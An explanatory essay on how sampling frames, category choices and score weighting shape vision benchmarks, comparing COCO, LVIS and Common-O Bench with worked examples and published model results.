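# Which objects, which photographs, which places: representativeness in benchmarks for vision models

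## What a vision benchmark score estimates

A vision benchmark is a fixed set of images, with labels or questions and their correct answers, that researchers use to score AI models on what they can make out in pictures. The score, usually a single percentage, covers only the pictures in the set. But people tend to treat it as a measure of how well a model sees in general, because companies quote it when they release a model and buyers use it to choose between models. The people who built the set had to decide whether to favour everyday objects or rare ones, clear photographs or awkward ones, one part of the world or many. Different choices would change a model's score and could change which of two models scores higher.

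Most vision benchmarks use one of three formats. In image classification, the model has to name the subject of a photograph, typically by picking from a fixed list of labels. The best-known example is ImageNet, which appeared in 2009 and has 1,000 classes in its standard version. In object detection, the model has to draw a box around every instance of certain kinds of object in a photograph. COCO, the usual test, has 80 kinds. In visual question answering (VQA), the model answers a written question about an image, such as what the person on the left is holding. Researchers now use VQA mostly to test vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and answer in text.

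### Populations, frames and weights

The terms for judging such a set come from survey statistics. The *target population* is all the images, objects or questions that the score should support conclusions about, such as all the photographs that blind users of a phone app will take next year. Nobody has a list of those photographs, so benchmark makers draw from a *sampling frame*, a source they do have, such as a photo-sharing site, a word list or the homes of volunteers. The textbook Bit by Bit illustrates the gap between population and frame with the poll that the magazine *Literary Digest* ran before the 1936 US presidential election. The target population was the voters, but the frame was ten million names, mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, and the magazine forecast the wrong winner.

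ImageNet has a similar gap, even though its makers translated their web searches for pictures of each class into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, cite a later count in which 45% of the pictures came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India.

Collecting more pictures from the same biased source does not remove the bias. Baltes and Ralph (2020) point out in *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* that no sample size can overcome a biased sampling frame. A simulation in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) drew samples of chatbot answers in which the answers users had rejected turned up about twice as often as the rest, then treated those samples as random. As the samples grew, the error stayed the same but the confidence intervals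 narrowed around the wrong value, so the 95% intervals missed the true value well over 5% of the time.

Within a frame, the makers can sort items into groups, for instance rare objects, or photographs from one region. Each group is a *stratum*. A *quota* fixes how many items, or what share of them, must come from a stratum. A *weight* is the share that a stratum has in the final score, and it need not equal the stratum's share of the pictures. With wₖ for the weight of stratum k, aₖ for the model's accuracy on it, and weights that add up to 1, the score is

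S = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … = Σ wₖaₖ

The weights a benchmark gives to common and rare objects can determine which model scores higher. Suppose model A correctly names 95% of common objects and 40% of rare ones, while model B correctly names 85% and 80%. Model A scores higher only if common objects receive more than 80% of the weight.

| Share of common objects | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89.5% | 84.5% |
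| 80% | 84.0% | 84.0% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 82.5% |

The models are the same in every row. If w is the share of common objects, A scores 40 + 55w and B scores 80 + 5w, so they tie when w is 0.8. A is ten points better on common objects and forty points worse on rare ones, so it scores higher overall only when there are more than four common objects for every rare one.

This kind of reordering also happens with real models, at least in language benchmarks. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) grouped the prompts of existing benchmarks by which models got them right, then reweighted the groups in several ways. Some models moved by up to five ranks. The weights came from the models' own results, not from a population of users, so the experiment shows that the rankings depend on the weights but not which ranking is correct.

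A benchmark can contain a far larger share of rare objects than daily life does and still estimate everyday accuracy, because the weights don't have to match the picture counts. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (Hait, 2026) separates the target distribution, which defines what the evaluator is estimating, from the sampling policy, which determines where the evaluator collects data. Suppose the invented benchmark has 500 pictures of common objects and 500 of rare ones. A's plain average is 67.5%, but weighting common objects by 0.9 and rare ones by 0.1 gives the everyday score of 89.5% again.

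The even split makes A's everyday score only slightly less precise. By the standard variance formula, with random draws inside each stratum, the chance error in that score is about 0.9 points with 500 common and 500 rare pictures, and about 0.8 points with 900 common and 100 rare. The even split also reduces the error in A's accuracy on rare objects from about 4.9 points to about 2.2. On these numbers, it looks like the better design even for someone who cares mostly about everyday use, provided the makers publish the accuracy for each stratum. Weighting cannot make up for a stratum with no pictures at all.

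Benchmark makers also have an advantage over pollsters, because they choose which items to test and don't face nonresponse. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* therefore argues for probability sampling, in which every item has a known chance of selection. But this advantage applies only within the pool of items being sampled. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) weights each stratum by its share of the population and proves the resulting estimate unbiased, where the population is the complete set of evaluation items. The proof doesn't establish whether that set resembles the world's kitchens or streets, which depends on the sampling frame.

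### Common in whose surroundings

The weights matter because models do better on some kinds of object than on others, and the differences are related to how often each kind appears. In any large collection of pictures, a few kinds (the *head*) appear very often and a great many (the *long tail*) appear rarely.

Parashar, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models*, counted how often each ImageNet class appears in the captions of LAION, an open collection of captioned web images on which developers train models. They asked a chatbot for synonyms of each class name, searched the captions for all of them, and used a second language model to remove false matches, such as "Tiger Woods" for the animal. The counts were long-tailed, meaning that a few classes had many matches and many classes had few, and accuracy rose with the number of matches. CLIP, a model that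 matches pictures to captions, scored between 60% and 80% on ImageNet overall but below 10% on more than ten classes, including the night snake. Chatbots of the time, including GPT-4V, also failed on the night snake.

Part of the correlation between caption counts and accuracy may come from the benchmark's *granularity*, which is how specific an answer must be to count as correct. A night snake is rare in captions, but it is also hard to tell from other snakes, and a test that accepted "snake" would have been far easier. Rare objects often have fine-grained names, so the correlation cannot separate the effects of frequency and granularity.

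Developers have tried to reduce the imbalance between common and rare concepts in training data, with limited success. Parashar and colleagues looked at MetaCLIP, a model whose makers used 500,000 search phrases and took at most 20,000 images for each. The average phrase yielded about 1,200 images, and more than half yielded fewer than 50. The web had few pictures of a poke bonnet (an old style of hat) or the fungus gyromitra.

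Frequency on the web is a poor guide to frequency in life. Hinges and light switches are in every building, but people rarely post captioned photographs of them, while weddings are overrepresented online. Frequency in training data differs again, because developers filter and cap what they collect, and because caption counts measure words rather than objects. "ATM" is ten times as frequent in LAION as "cash machine", though both names refer to the same machine. A benchmark maker who uses caption counts to decide which objects are common will therefore get a different list from one who surveys the objects in people's homes.

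A list of household objects depends on whose houses it covers. Raji and colleagues report a 2019 finding that an ImageNet built from Hindi search queries would look drastically different for "wedding" and even for an ordinary category like "spice". Dollar Street, a collection of photographs from homes at many income levels, shows that household goods also differ with income. Even so, dataset makers often don't say what population their categories are meant to represent. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard, 2022) gives the example of a 2019 dataset of scanned indoor objects whose makers chose "15 common categories" without explaining how they chose them or from what larger set of indoor objects.

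### What "representative" can mean

Benchmark makers tend to defend their selection by calling it representative, a word with several conflicting meanings. In 1979 the statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller classified how writers used it. Baltes and Ralph list five meanings: approval without evidence, a selection free of selective forces, a miniature of the population, a typical or ideal case, and a sample in which every class has at least some members. In *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, Chasalow and Levy (2021) discuss the word's use in politics, where it also implies that everyone with a stake should be included.

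The miniature is the oldest of these in survey work. Anders Kiær, the head of Norway's statistical office, proposed it to the International Statistical Institute in 1895. *The First Controversy*, a Statistics Canada history, describes him as asking his colleagues to accept that a carefully chosen part could stand in for a full count. If nine in ten objects people handle in kitchens are mugs, spoons and the like, a miniature made of 1,000 kitchen pictures would show such things in 900 of them. The other 100 pictures would have to cover every other kind of kitchen object, and most kinds would not appear at all.

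A benchmark maker who wants coverage could take one picture of each of 1,000 kinds of object, an approach that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard compare to Noah's Ark. The set would include every kind on the list, but a fondue fork would count as much as a spoon, so it would badly misrepresent how common each object is in kitchens.

A sample of typical cases can also be unrepresentative, because it leaves out variation. A set of mugs photographed upright in the middle of the frame shows what people think of when they hear "mug", but it omits mugs in a full sink. ImageNet has this fault, since its objects tend to sit at the centre of the picture. A sample can even be typical because of whom it omits. Chasalow and Levy describe *Middletown*, a study of Muncie, Indiana, that became a bestseller in 1929. Robert and Helen Lynd, who wrote it, wanted a city "as representative as possible of contemporary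 American life". They chose one with few Black and foreign-born residents, and left the answers of Black schoolchildren out of their tables. Newspapers treated the book as a portrait of the country.

Even a test set that matches the proportions of its population can serve a small group badly, because the group's few pictures barely affect the total score and are too few to give a reliable score of their own. Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji therefore proposed "user-representative" test sets, which deliberately contain equal numbers from each subgroup of users, whatever the subgroup's size. "Representative" can also mean that no selective forces shaped the sample. A test set is not representative in this sense if its makers used a *difficulty filter*, a rule that keeps or drops items according to whether existing models answer them correctly. Such a set can cover every continent and every kind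 of object and still consist only of pictures that last year's models got wrong.

Weighting removes some of the conflict between covering rare objects and matching the population's proportions. Jerzy Neyman's 1934 paper on stratified sampling applied the word "representative" to the sampling method rather than the sample. Under this definition, items may have unequal chances of selection as long as the statistician knows the chances and corrects for them. A benchmark can then oversample rare objects and weight the results to match the population. The correction works only for characteristics that the makers recorded. If they sorted by kind of object and did not record the country, they cannot weight by country afterwards.

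Dataset papers mostly appeal to coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard read the 108 papers that introduced new datasets in the 2021 datasets track of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and found the coverage sense in 61% and the miniature sense in 14%. Among 32 such papers at ICCV, a computer-vision conference, the shares were 84% and 31%. A paper could use several senses. A plain average over a coverage dataset is an odd quantity because it weights each kind by the number of pictures it happened to receive, and usually nobody chose those numbers to describe anything.

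### "General" ability

Some targets may have no right weights. Raji and colleagues take roughly this position, denying that any benchmark can measure general visual ability. Their paper's title comes from a 1974 children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms are arbitrary categories, such as the Carrot Room, and a door labeled "Everything Else" leads outdoors.

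ImageNet is their main case in vision. Its makers presented it as "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world". The classes come from twelve branches of WordNet, an English lexical database that linguists had built for other purposes, and they range from particular dog breeds to "New Zealand beach". They argue that a test of general ability would need classes based on an account of what visual ability consists of, whereas ImageNet's came from what was available. Its pictures also come from particular places and a particular period, as any pictures must. Enlarging the set does not remove these limits, and it makes careful labelling harder. Meanwhile, the whole field tunes its methods to the benchmark, and companies cite the score as evidence that a product will work.

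A modest random sample can estimate an average over a huge population well, as when a poll of a thousand people describes a whole country, but only if the population is defined and a sampling frame covers it. "Everything visible" has no such frame, and no agreed answer to how much a night snake should count relative to a mug. Chasalow and Levy quote a Jorge Luis Borges story about the same difficulty, in which a group tries to assemble a congress that represents all of humanity and keeps discovering new categories of person who need a delegate. The argument of Raji and colleagues is therefore strongest when read as an argument about undefined populations, rather than about the limited number of pictures.

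A single score can't show how broad a model's ability is. If a model does well on many test sets drawn from unrelated sampling frames, that is some evidence of a broad ability, and researchers can test the inference by building another set.

Raji and colleagues want to keep benchmarks for concrete, well-scoped tasks, such as naming the objects on a stated list in photographs from stated places. Benchmarks for such tasks need more careful sampling than is usual. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 17.1% used random sampling from a defined task space, while 12.3% relied entirely on readily available data and another 27.0% did so in part. They recommend random or stratified sampling, and note that a small, well-designed set can support firmer conclusions than a large one.

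For questions about broader abilities, Raji and colleagues point to other methods, including audits, error analysis and disaggregated analysis, which reports results separately for each group. In the formula, disaggregated analysis means publishing every aₖ and letting readers choose the weights. The developer of a kitchen robot and the developer of a field guide to snakes could then look at the same two accuracies for models A and B and rightly choose different models.

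## COCO and LVIS: the same photographs labelled with 80 and with 1,203 kinds of object

Two of the most widely used detection benchmarks use the same photographs. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) labels 80 everyday kinds of object in them, and *LVIS* (Gupta, Dollár and Girshick, 2019) labels well over a thousand. Comparing a model's scores on the two therefore shows fairly directly how the choice of objects affects a score.

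### Eighty common objects

Lin and colleagues wanted kinds of object that would represent object categories in general, matter in practical applications, and appear often enough to collect in bulk. They started from the 20 categories of PASCAL VOC, an earlier detection benchmark, and a list of the most frequently used words for visible things. They also asked several children aged four to eight to name every object they could see, indoors and outdoors. These sources gave 272 candidates. The co-authors scored each candidate from 1 to 5, considering how common and useful it was and how varied the set would be. They favoured high scorers but kept groups such as animals, vehicles and furniture balanced, and dropped kinds for which 5,000 examples would be hard to find. They kept every PASCAL VOC category for compatibility, and the final list had 91 kinds of object.

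For the 2014 release, annotators outlined only 80 of these, so the benchmark has no labels for some common objects. It leaves out hats, shoes and eyeglasses because they appeared too often, and mirrors, windows, doors and street signs because they were ambiguous and hard to label. It also leaves out plates because they were easy to confuse with bowls, desks because they were easy to confuse with dining tables, and blenders and hair brushes because there were too few of them.

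The vote did not follow frequency closely. Pens and pencils ranked above giraffes, skis and skateboards, but COCO includes the last three and leaves out pens. The balancing of groups probably explains this, since giraffes helped to fill the animal group and skis the sports group. Door handles, power outlets and light switches were also candidates, but none was chosen. "Common" in COCO's name therefore reflects the judgement of ten researchers, who considered frequency along with other factors.

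In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found that people prefer to name things at one level of detail, which they called the basic level. Shown a picture, people tend to say "chair" rather than "furniture" or "kitchen chair", and children learn such names early. Lin and colleagues used the closely related idea of an entry-level category, the label people ordinarily use, so COCO has "dog" but not "mammal" or "German shepherd". Asking small children was a sensible way to find such labels. But the basic level concerns only how specific a name is, so "unicycle" is about as basic as "bicycle" even though far fewer people own one.

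COCO's makers thus restricted both the granularity and the frequency of their categories. For LVIS, Gupta and colleagues kept mostly to entry-level names but lifted the restriction on frequency, which makes the effects of granularity and frequency easier to separate than they were with the night snake.

COCO is difficult more because of its photographs than because of the kinds of object it labels. A web search for "bike" returns unobstructed bicycles in profile, in the middle of a tidy photograph, and Lin and colleagues suspected that detectors worked well only on such views. They searched Flickr, a photo-sharing site whose pictures lean towards North America and Europe, for pairs of objects, such as "dog + car", and for objects together with one of 40 kinds of scene. They took at most five pictures from one photographer within a short time, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to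 remove the posed ones. The remaining 328,000 photographs contain on average 7.7 labelled objects of 3.5 kinds. Only 10% show a single kind of object, compared with more than 60% in PASCAL VOC and in ImageNet's detection set.

To see how the photographs affected scores, "Microsoft COCO: Common Objects in Context" took a detector trained on PASCAL VOC and tested it on both benchmarks, using only the 20 kinds of object they share. The detector's average score fell from 29.6 on PASCAL VOC to 16.9 on COCO, a loss of nearly half caused by COCO's more cluttered pictures of the same kinds of object.

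### How annotators found the other thousand

Gupta and colleagues started with a list of about 8,800 WordNet entries for concrete common nouns. They removed proper names so that nobody would have to identify a particular landmark. Each entry groups synonyms, so "backpack" and "rucksack" count as one category. Annotators labelled 10,000 COCO pictures using this list, and the researchers cut it to the entries the annotators had used. They repeated both steps once, and after some manual editing 1,723 entries remained. LVIS annotators chose names from this list with the help of an autocomplete box, so the vocabulary was not open, although people often describe it that way.

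The labelling ran in six stages. In the first, an annotator put a point on one object in a photograph and named it. The next annotator saw that point and had to mark an object of a different kind, or skip the picture if nothing was left to name. After three skips the picture was finished. In a photograph of a kitchen, early annotators would mark the table and the chairs, and later ones would mark what was left, such as a colander hanging behind the door. The team ran this stage twice and kept only the categories found in both runs for a given picture, so two people had to choose the same name independently.

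In the second stage, five annotators checked the name given to each marked object against its definition and marked every other object of that kind in the photograph. Others then drew detailed outlines, and up to five reviewers judged each one, sending it back if two of them rejected it. After four rounds of drawing and review, more than 99% of the marked objects had an acceptable outline. In the fifth stage, annotators looked for objects that everyone had missed. In the sixth, the team looked for photographs that did not contain each category. They drew photographs at random from those where nobody had spotted the category, asked up to five people whether it was there, and discarded the photograph if anyone said yes. They stopped once they had confirmed the category's absence in 1% of the images.

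Before the first release, the researchers also voted on whether the examples in each of 1,415 categories looked like one consistent kind of thing. They removed about 18% of the categories, which contained about 10% of the labelled objects. The current version, 1.0, has 1,203 categories.

### Checking each photograph for only some categories

Annotators have not checked most LVIS photographs for most categories. Gupta and colleagues call LVIS a federated dataset because it combines many small datasets, one for each category. The dataset for "colander" has a positive set of photographs in which annotators have marked every colander, and a negative set in which they have confirmed that there is none. If a detector reports a colander in any other photograph, the evaluation ignores it. The detector cannot exploit this because it isn't told which categories count in which photograph.

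One reason for the design is that it reduces the amount of labelling. Checking 160,000 photographs for 1,203 categories would take about 190 million yes-or-no judgements. LVIS caps the positive set for any category at 1% of the images, and the negative set has the same target size, so the evaluation needs answers for fewer than four million pairs of photograph and category. The cap also keeps annotators from spending their time on very common things. People make up 30% of the labelled objects in COCO, whereas Gupta and colleagues expected no category in LVIS to exceed about 3%.

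Federated labelling also makes scoring fairer. COCO's 80 categories are well separated, but with a thousand, some objects belong to more than one. A toy deer is both a toy and a deer, and if the annotators wrote only "toy", a detector that answered "deer" would lose points for a correct answer. Labelling every object with every name that fits would solve this, but annotators would have to rule on thousands of doubtful cases. In a federated dataset the researchers can keep the cases where annotators agreed and leave the others out of the score. To check that the gaps in the labels did no harm, they scored three detectors trained on COCO against the LVIS labels for COCO's own categories. The results came within a point of the original scores (38.8 against 38.2 for the smallest model).

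### Average precision, and the weight of a rare object

Both benchmarks report average precision, or AP. A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a category name and a confidence. To score it on scissors, the evaluator sorts its scissors boxes from the whole test set by confidence and works down the list. Precision is the share of boxes so far that contain scissors, and recall is the share of all the scissors in the set that the detector has found. AP is the average precision as recall rises. Suppose the set contains two pairs of scissors, and the detector's first box is right, its second wrong and its third right. Precision is 100% when it reaches the first pair and 67% when it reaches the second, so in the simplest version AP is 83%.

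A predicted box counts as correct if its overlap with the annotator's box, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover, reaches a threshold. COCO and LVIS repeat the calculation for ten thresholds from 50% to 95% and average the results. They then take the plain mean over categories, so in the weighting formula each category is a stratum and all strata have the same weight.

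Almost a third of the labelled objects in COCO are people, yet "person" has one-eightieth of the weight in the score, the same as "toaster". This makes the score a strange measure of everyday performance. *OV-DEIM* (2026), which introduced a fast detector, describes COCO's categories as mostly common and fairly evenly distributed, despite the large share of people.

The effect is far larger in LVIS. Gupta and colleagues sort categories by the number of training images in which each appears into rare (1 to 10), common (11 to 100) and frequent (more than 100). Version 1.0 has 337 rare, 461 common and 405 frequent categories. *MosaicOS* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2021) counts how many categories in each band appear in the validation set, the 19,809 images on which most papers report results. The last column is calculated from the average number of labelled objects per category, given in *Evaluating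 Large-Vocabulary Object Detectors* (Dave, Dollár and colleagues, 2021).

| Band | Categories | Share of all 1,203 | Present in validation | Share of the validation score | Share of labelled objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 337 | 28.0% | 178 | 17.2% | 0.5% |
| Common | 461 | 38.3% | 452 | 43.7% | 5.3% |
| Frequent | 405 | 33.7% | 405 | 39.1% | 94.2% |

Rare categories would have 28% of the weight in the overall score if every category counted. But 159 of them have no example in the validation images, so the evaluator skips them and the weight falls to 17%. Results for a baseline detector in the paper by Dave and colleagues confirm the smaller figure. The detector scores 12.6 on rare, 21.1 on common and 28.6 on frequent categories, and 22.6 overall. Averaging the first three scores with the validation weights gives 22.6, while the weights from the full list would give 21.2.

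Rare categories contain half a percent of the objects, so even a 17% weight is about 34 times their proportional share. A rare category that appears in the validation set has about seven objects there, and a frequent one has 569, so each rare object counts roughly eighty times as much as a frequent one. The cap on positive sets limits how many frequent objects are counted, so the true share of rare objects in the photographs must be even smaller.

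Changing the weights can change the ranking of real detectors, as it did for the invented models A and B. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026), which introduced a family of fast detectors, includes LVIS scores for one of its new models, YOLOE-26m, and for an older one, YOLOE-11l. The older model leads overall, 26.3 to 25.7. It is ahead on common and frequent categories, but on rare ones the new model leads 26.7 to 22.7. If each of the three bands were weighted by its share of the full category list, and the missing rare categories scored like those present, YOLOE-26m would lead overall, 25.7 to 25.5.

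The weight of the rare band also grows with the number of test images, because a larger set includes more of the rare categories. In the first release, version 0.5, rare categories made up 15.1% of the categories in the 5,000 validation images and 28.2% of those in the 20,000 test images. One detector scored 24.4 on the validation set and 18.4 on the test set. The change in mix accounts for perhaps two points of that six-point drop. Gupta and colleagues traced much of the rest to AP's tendency to be higher on a small test set than on a large one from the same source, especially for rare categories. Three detectors of different sizes all lost points in this way, but their ranking stayed the same.

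LVIS lets a detector return at most 300 boxes per photograph, which is fewer than the number of categories. Dave and colleagues found that confident boxes for frequent objects therefore crowd out correct but less confident boxes for rare ones. When they raised the limit to 10,000, the baseline's score on rare categories rose from 12.6 to 19.8, while a detector's score on COCO hardly changed. The limit also made the score easy to game. Keeping only the 10,000 most confident boxes for each category, with no other change, raised the score by 1.2 points overall and by 2.9 on rare categories, about as much as a typical new method does. They proposed limiting boxes per category over the whole test set instead of per photograph. Researchers now often report this "fixed" AP alongside the old one, and the two can differ a good deal. For example, the smallest OV-DEIM model improved on earlier work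 on rare categories by 31% under the old rule and by 15% under the fixed one.

### Is the long tail natural?

Gupta and colleagues write that LVIS "naturally has a long tail", because a few kinds of object account for most of what appears in natural images. Their procedure partly supports this. The photographs predate the vocabulary, nobody searched for rare categories, and no classifier helped choose the images. The first 5,000 photographs contained 977 categories, and later batches kept adding new ones.

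The photographs in LVIS came from COCO's Flickr searches for pairs of categories from a list of 91. All 80 categories that COCO released have a counterpart in LVIS, and nearly all of them had thousands of examples before LVIS existed. That is why giraffes are a frequent category in LVIS. Bird feeders, which no one searched for, have about a dozen images in version 0.5.

The older SUN dataset contains photographs collected by type of scene and then labelled with the objects in them. Lin and colleagues report that it has 20,213 walls and 7,971 chairs, but 349 boats and 179 airplanes. So SUN has a long tail too, and the steep drop from a few common kinds of object to many uncommon ones seems to persist when photographs are sampled differently. But the kinds in the tail change, since airplanes are scarce in SUN and plentiful in COCO, which inherited the category from PASCAL VOC.

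Zhang and colleagues compared LVIS with the full ImageNet and found that an object with fewer than ten training images in LVIS usually has more than 1,000 in ImageNet. They argue that pictures of whole scenes reflect how often objects occur in daily life, since nobody took them to show one particular object, whereas people photograph a single object when it is unusual. This is plausible for snapshots, but less so for photographs found through searches like "dog + car". ImageNet's counts don't reflect daily life any better, because its makers set out to find hundreds of pictures for every class. The comparison does show that pictures of objects that are rare in LVIS, such as bird feeders, are usually easy to find by searching for the object's name.

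The bands also depend on how many images were labelled. Between version 0.5 and version 1.0, the number of training images grew from about 57,000 to 100,000, and the number of rare categories fell from 454 to 337. Some of that drop came from changes to the category list, but a category with eight images in the smaller set would be expected to have about fourteen in the larger one, which would make it common. Gupta and colleagues chose the cut-offs to study how well models learn from few examples. An absolute count makes sense for that purpose, but it is a poor measure of how rare something is in the world.

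### The case for everyday objects

The obvious argument for COCO's shorter list is that most of the mistakes users notice will involve cups, chairs and people, because those are most of what a camera sees. That supports giving everyday objects a large weight, but perhaps not leaving out rarer ones. LVIS contains every COCO category, so a developer who cares mainly about everyday objects can use its score for frequent categories and ignore the rest.

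A stronger argument for common objects is that annotators agree about them more. Everybody knows what a chair is, so many people can label chairs quickly and consistently, and when a model disagrees with the label, the model is more likely to be wrong. Even so, Lin and colleagues needed eight annotators per picture to find nearly everything, and seven of the co-authors, acting as experts, often disagreed about whether an object was present. The team also dropped some common objects, such as doors and mirrors, for being too ambiguous.

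Gupta and colleagues ran most of the LVIS labelling pipeline twice on the same 5,000 images, and the labels matched well, with an F1 score of 0.87 (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 would be perfect agreement). Both runs started from the same list of spotted categories, though, so the test did not measure whether two teams would notice the same things. The score was also calculated after applying a rule that two people must agree on a name. Getting reliable labels for uncommon objects looks possible, but it means discarding many names.

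The number of examples is, to my mind, where COCO's approach has the clearest advantage.

A rare LVIS category has 3.6 objects on average in the validation set, and many have none. When Gupta and colleagues trained the same detector five times, the standard deviation of its score was 0.07 points on frequent categories and 0.8 points on rare ones. A reported gain of one point on rare categories may therefore be due to chance. Scores for single categories are even noisier, which is one reason the LVIS test server returns only overall scores.

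### The case against

The first complaint about COCO is that it no longer separates good models. A strong detector that Gupta and colleagues used in 2019 scored 47.8 on COCO. *DINOv3* (2025), which introduced a large image model from Meta, describes performance on COCO as "mostly saturated" and reports a score of 65.6 for the team's own detector, or 66.1 when it combined predictions from several altered copies of each picture.

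A score of 66 may be closer to the ceiling than it sounds, because the strictest thresholds require an overlap of 95% and COCO's annotations are not that exact. When Gupta and colleagues had experts redraw a sample of objects, COCO's outlines overlapped the experts' by only 83% to 87% on average, while two experts overlapped each other by 91% to 95%. COCO's boxes are derived from its outlines, so some of the remaining error probably comes from the labels.

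General-purpose models have also caught up with established detectors. *Detect Anything via Next Point Prediction* (Jiang, Huo and colleagues, 2025) presents a vision-language model that writes box coordinates as text. Without any training on COCO, the model achieved a higher F1 score on it than detectors such as Grounding DINO.

The more serious complaint is that a test made only of common objects cannot reveal failures on less common ones. In the first LVIS baselines, a standard detector with the training recipe and settings that worked on COCO scored 25.3 on frequent categories and only 0.8 on rare ones. Allowing more boxes and accepting less confident ones raised the rare score to about 3. Showing the model images with uncommon objects more often during training raised it to 13.4 and lowered the frequent score by only 0.6 points.

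That gap has since narrowed a great deal. The largest YOLOE-26 model, which takes category names as text and never trained on LVIS images, scores 27.5 on rare categories and 31.1 on frequent ones. The objects look the same as they did in 2019, so much of the original gap must have come from the shortage of training examples. Categories that are rare in LVIS are not especially rare in the huge outside collections used to train newer models.

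Researchers also use the rare band to test whether a detector can find objects it was not trained to detect. *NoOVD* (2026) follows the usual protocol, in which the detector trains on the 866 common and frequent categories and the 337 rare ones are treated as new. *Text-Guided Modality Correction for Open-Vocabulary Object Detection* (November 2026) describes a method that scored 28.6 on the rare categories and 37.7 overall. On a similar split of COCO, the method scored 41.6 on the held-out categories, under an easier rule that requires only 50% overlap.

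LVIS also has gaps, because its pictures come from COCO. *SAM 3* (2025) introduced a Meta model that outlines whatever a short phrase names, and reports results on a newer test with images from driving, robotics, first-person video, food logs, nature photography and art. The score combines how well a model can tell whether the named object is present and how well it outlines that object. A small version of Grounding DINO averaged 2.7, and another detector, OWLv2, averaged 7.6, or 11.5 after partial training on LVIS. SAM 3 averaged 49.6.

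Grounding DINO scored 10.5 on photographs of household objects, its best result, and 0.5 on food. Much of its difficulty was in deciding whether the object was present, which it did little better than guessing. AP measures that weakness poorly, because it ranks boxes within one category and does not require a confidence of 0.6 to mean the same for spoons as for forks. The new test changed the pictures, the phrases and the metric together, so the drop cannot be attributed to unusual objects alone.

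A benchmark maker who wants uncommon objects has to reserve images for them. *Fair Subset Selection across Overlapping Categories* (2026) tested ways of choosing 400 pictures from about 99,000 LVIS training images. Pictures chosen by the paper's own method covered 14 of the 337 rare categories, while pictures sampled evenly by category covered 164.

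## Common-O Bench: everyday objects used to test reasoning

COCO's makers favoured common objects partly because they matter in practice and are easy to collect in bulk. Common objects can also serve as a control. If a model can name everything in a picture but still answers a question about it wrongly, the fault probably lies in its reasoning rather than its vocabulary. *What's in Common?* (Ross, Bordes and colleagues, 2025), from Meta's AI research lab FAIR, applies this idea in Common-O Bench, a set of 10,586 questions. For each question, a model gets two pictures of household objects and a list of names, and must pick out every object that appears in both pictures.

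### How the team made the pictures

About 45% of the questions use photographs, and the rest use pictures the team rendered with a video-game engine. Four of the researchers, none with particular training in photography, took the photographs on their phones. Each chose up to seven objects and a background, such as a blanket, a counter or a floor. They photographed one object on the background, then added the others one at a time, taking a new photograph after each. They then moved to a new background and added the objects in a different order and at different angles. The guidelines required the objects to be near the centre, with only slight overlaps, and easy for a person to recognise, and prohibited people, animals, brands and logos.

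Every picture in Common-O Bench is posed, whereas COCO's makers paid workers to remove posed pictures. The guidelines contain no rule for choosing the objects, so the four researchers in effect sampled from whatever they had on hand. The limit of seven comes from a 1956 paper by the psychologist George Miller, who put the span of human memory at about seven items.

For the rendered pictures, the team placed digital copies of real objects at random in a scene and captured it from four camera positions. They rescaled the objects to prevent overlaps, so a rubber duck can be as big as a remote control. Each picture in the standard version has three to seven objects. A harder version, Common-O Complex, has 12,600 questions, all using rendered pictures with 8 to 16 objects each. Together, the two versions use 129 different objects.

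The team made new pictures because many benchmarks take theirs from the web, where developers also collect training data, so a high score may partly reflect memory. New pictures are a sensible precaution, but newness alone doesn't seem to lower scores. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared models' descriptions of scenes with people's and found that multimodal chatbots came close to human performance on 100 images that had never been online, much as they did on film scenes from the web. The precaution also becomes less effective over time, since anyone can now download the Common-O pictures.

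### All-or-nothing scoring

Each sample question that Ross and colleagues print has eight options: seven objects and "No objects are in common". An answer counts only if the model picks exactly the right set. A model that finds three of four shared objects scores zero on that question, the same as a model that finds none. With seven objects there are 128 possible answers, so a random guess would be right less than 1% of the time.

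To check recognition, the team also showed models one picture at a time and asked whether a given object was in it. The first two columns of figures below show their results. The last column is a calculation of the chance of getting seven such yes-or-no answers right in a row if the answers were independent.

| Model | One picture, one object | Two pictures, exact set | Seven single answers all right |
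|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.3% | 35.1% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 77.3% | 35.1% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 70.3% | 24.2% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 69.2% | 18.5% | 8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 72B | 77.7% | 14.8% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 65.2% | 13.3% | 5% |
| LlamaV-o1 11B | 77.3% | 8.9% | 16% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 73.4% | 5.1% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 Small | 78.3% | 3.3% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 69.8% | 3.1% | 8% |
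| LLaVA-OneVision 7B | 78.2% | 2.6% | 18% |
| PerceptionLM 8B | 84.6% | 1.9% | 31% |
| PerceptionLM 3B | 79.6% | 1.0% | 20% |

(For LLaVA-OneVision 7B, the average over resampled data is 69.7% and not 78.2%, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.)

Across the models, 53% of answers included at least one object that the pictures did not share. On Common-O Complex, none of the 13 models with published scores got above 0.1%. Scores this close to zero can't be used to rank the models, and they give little information about why the models fail.

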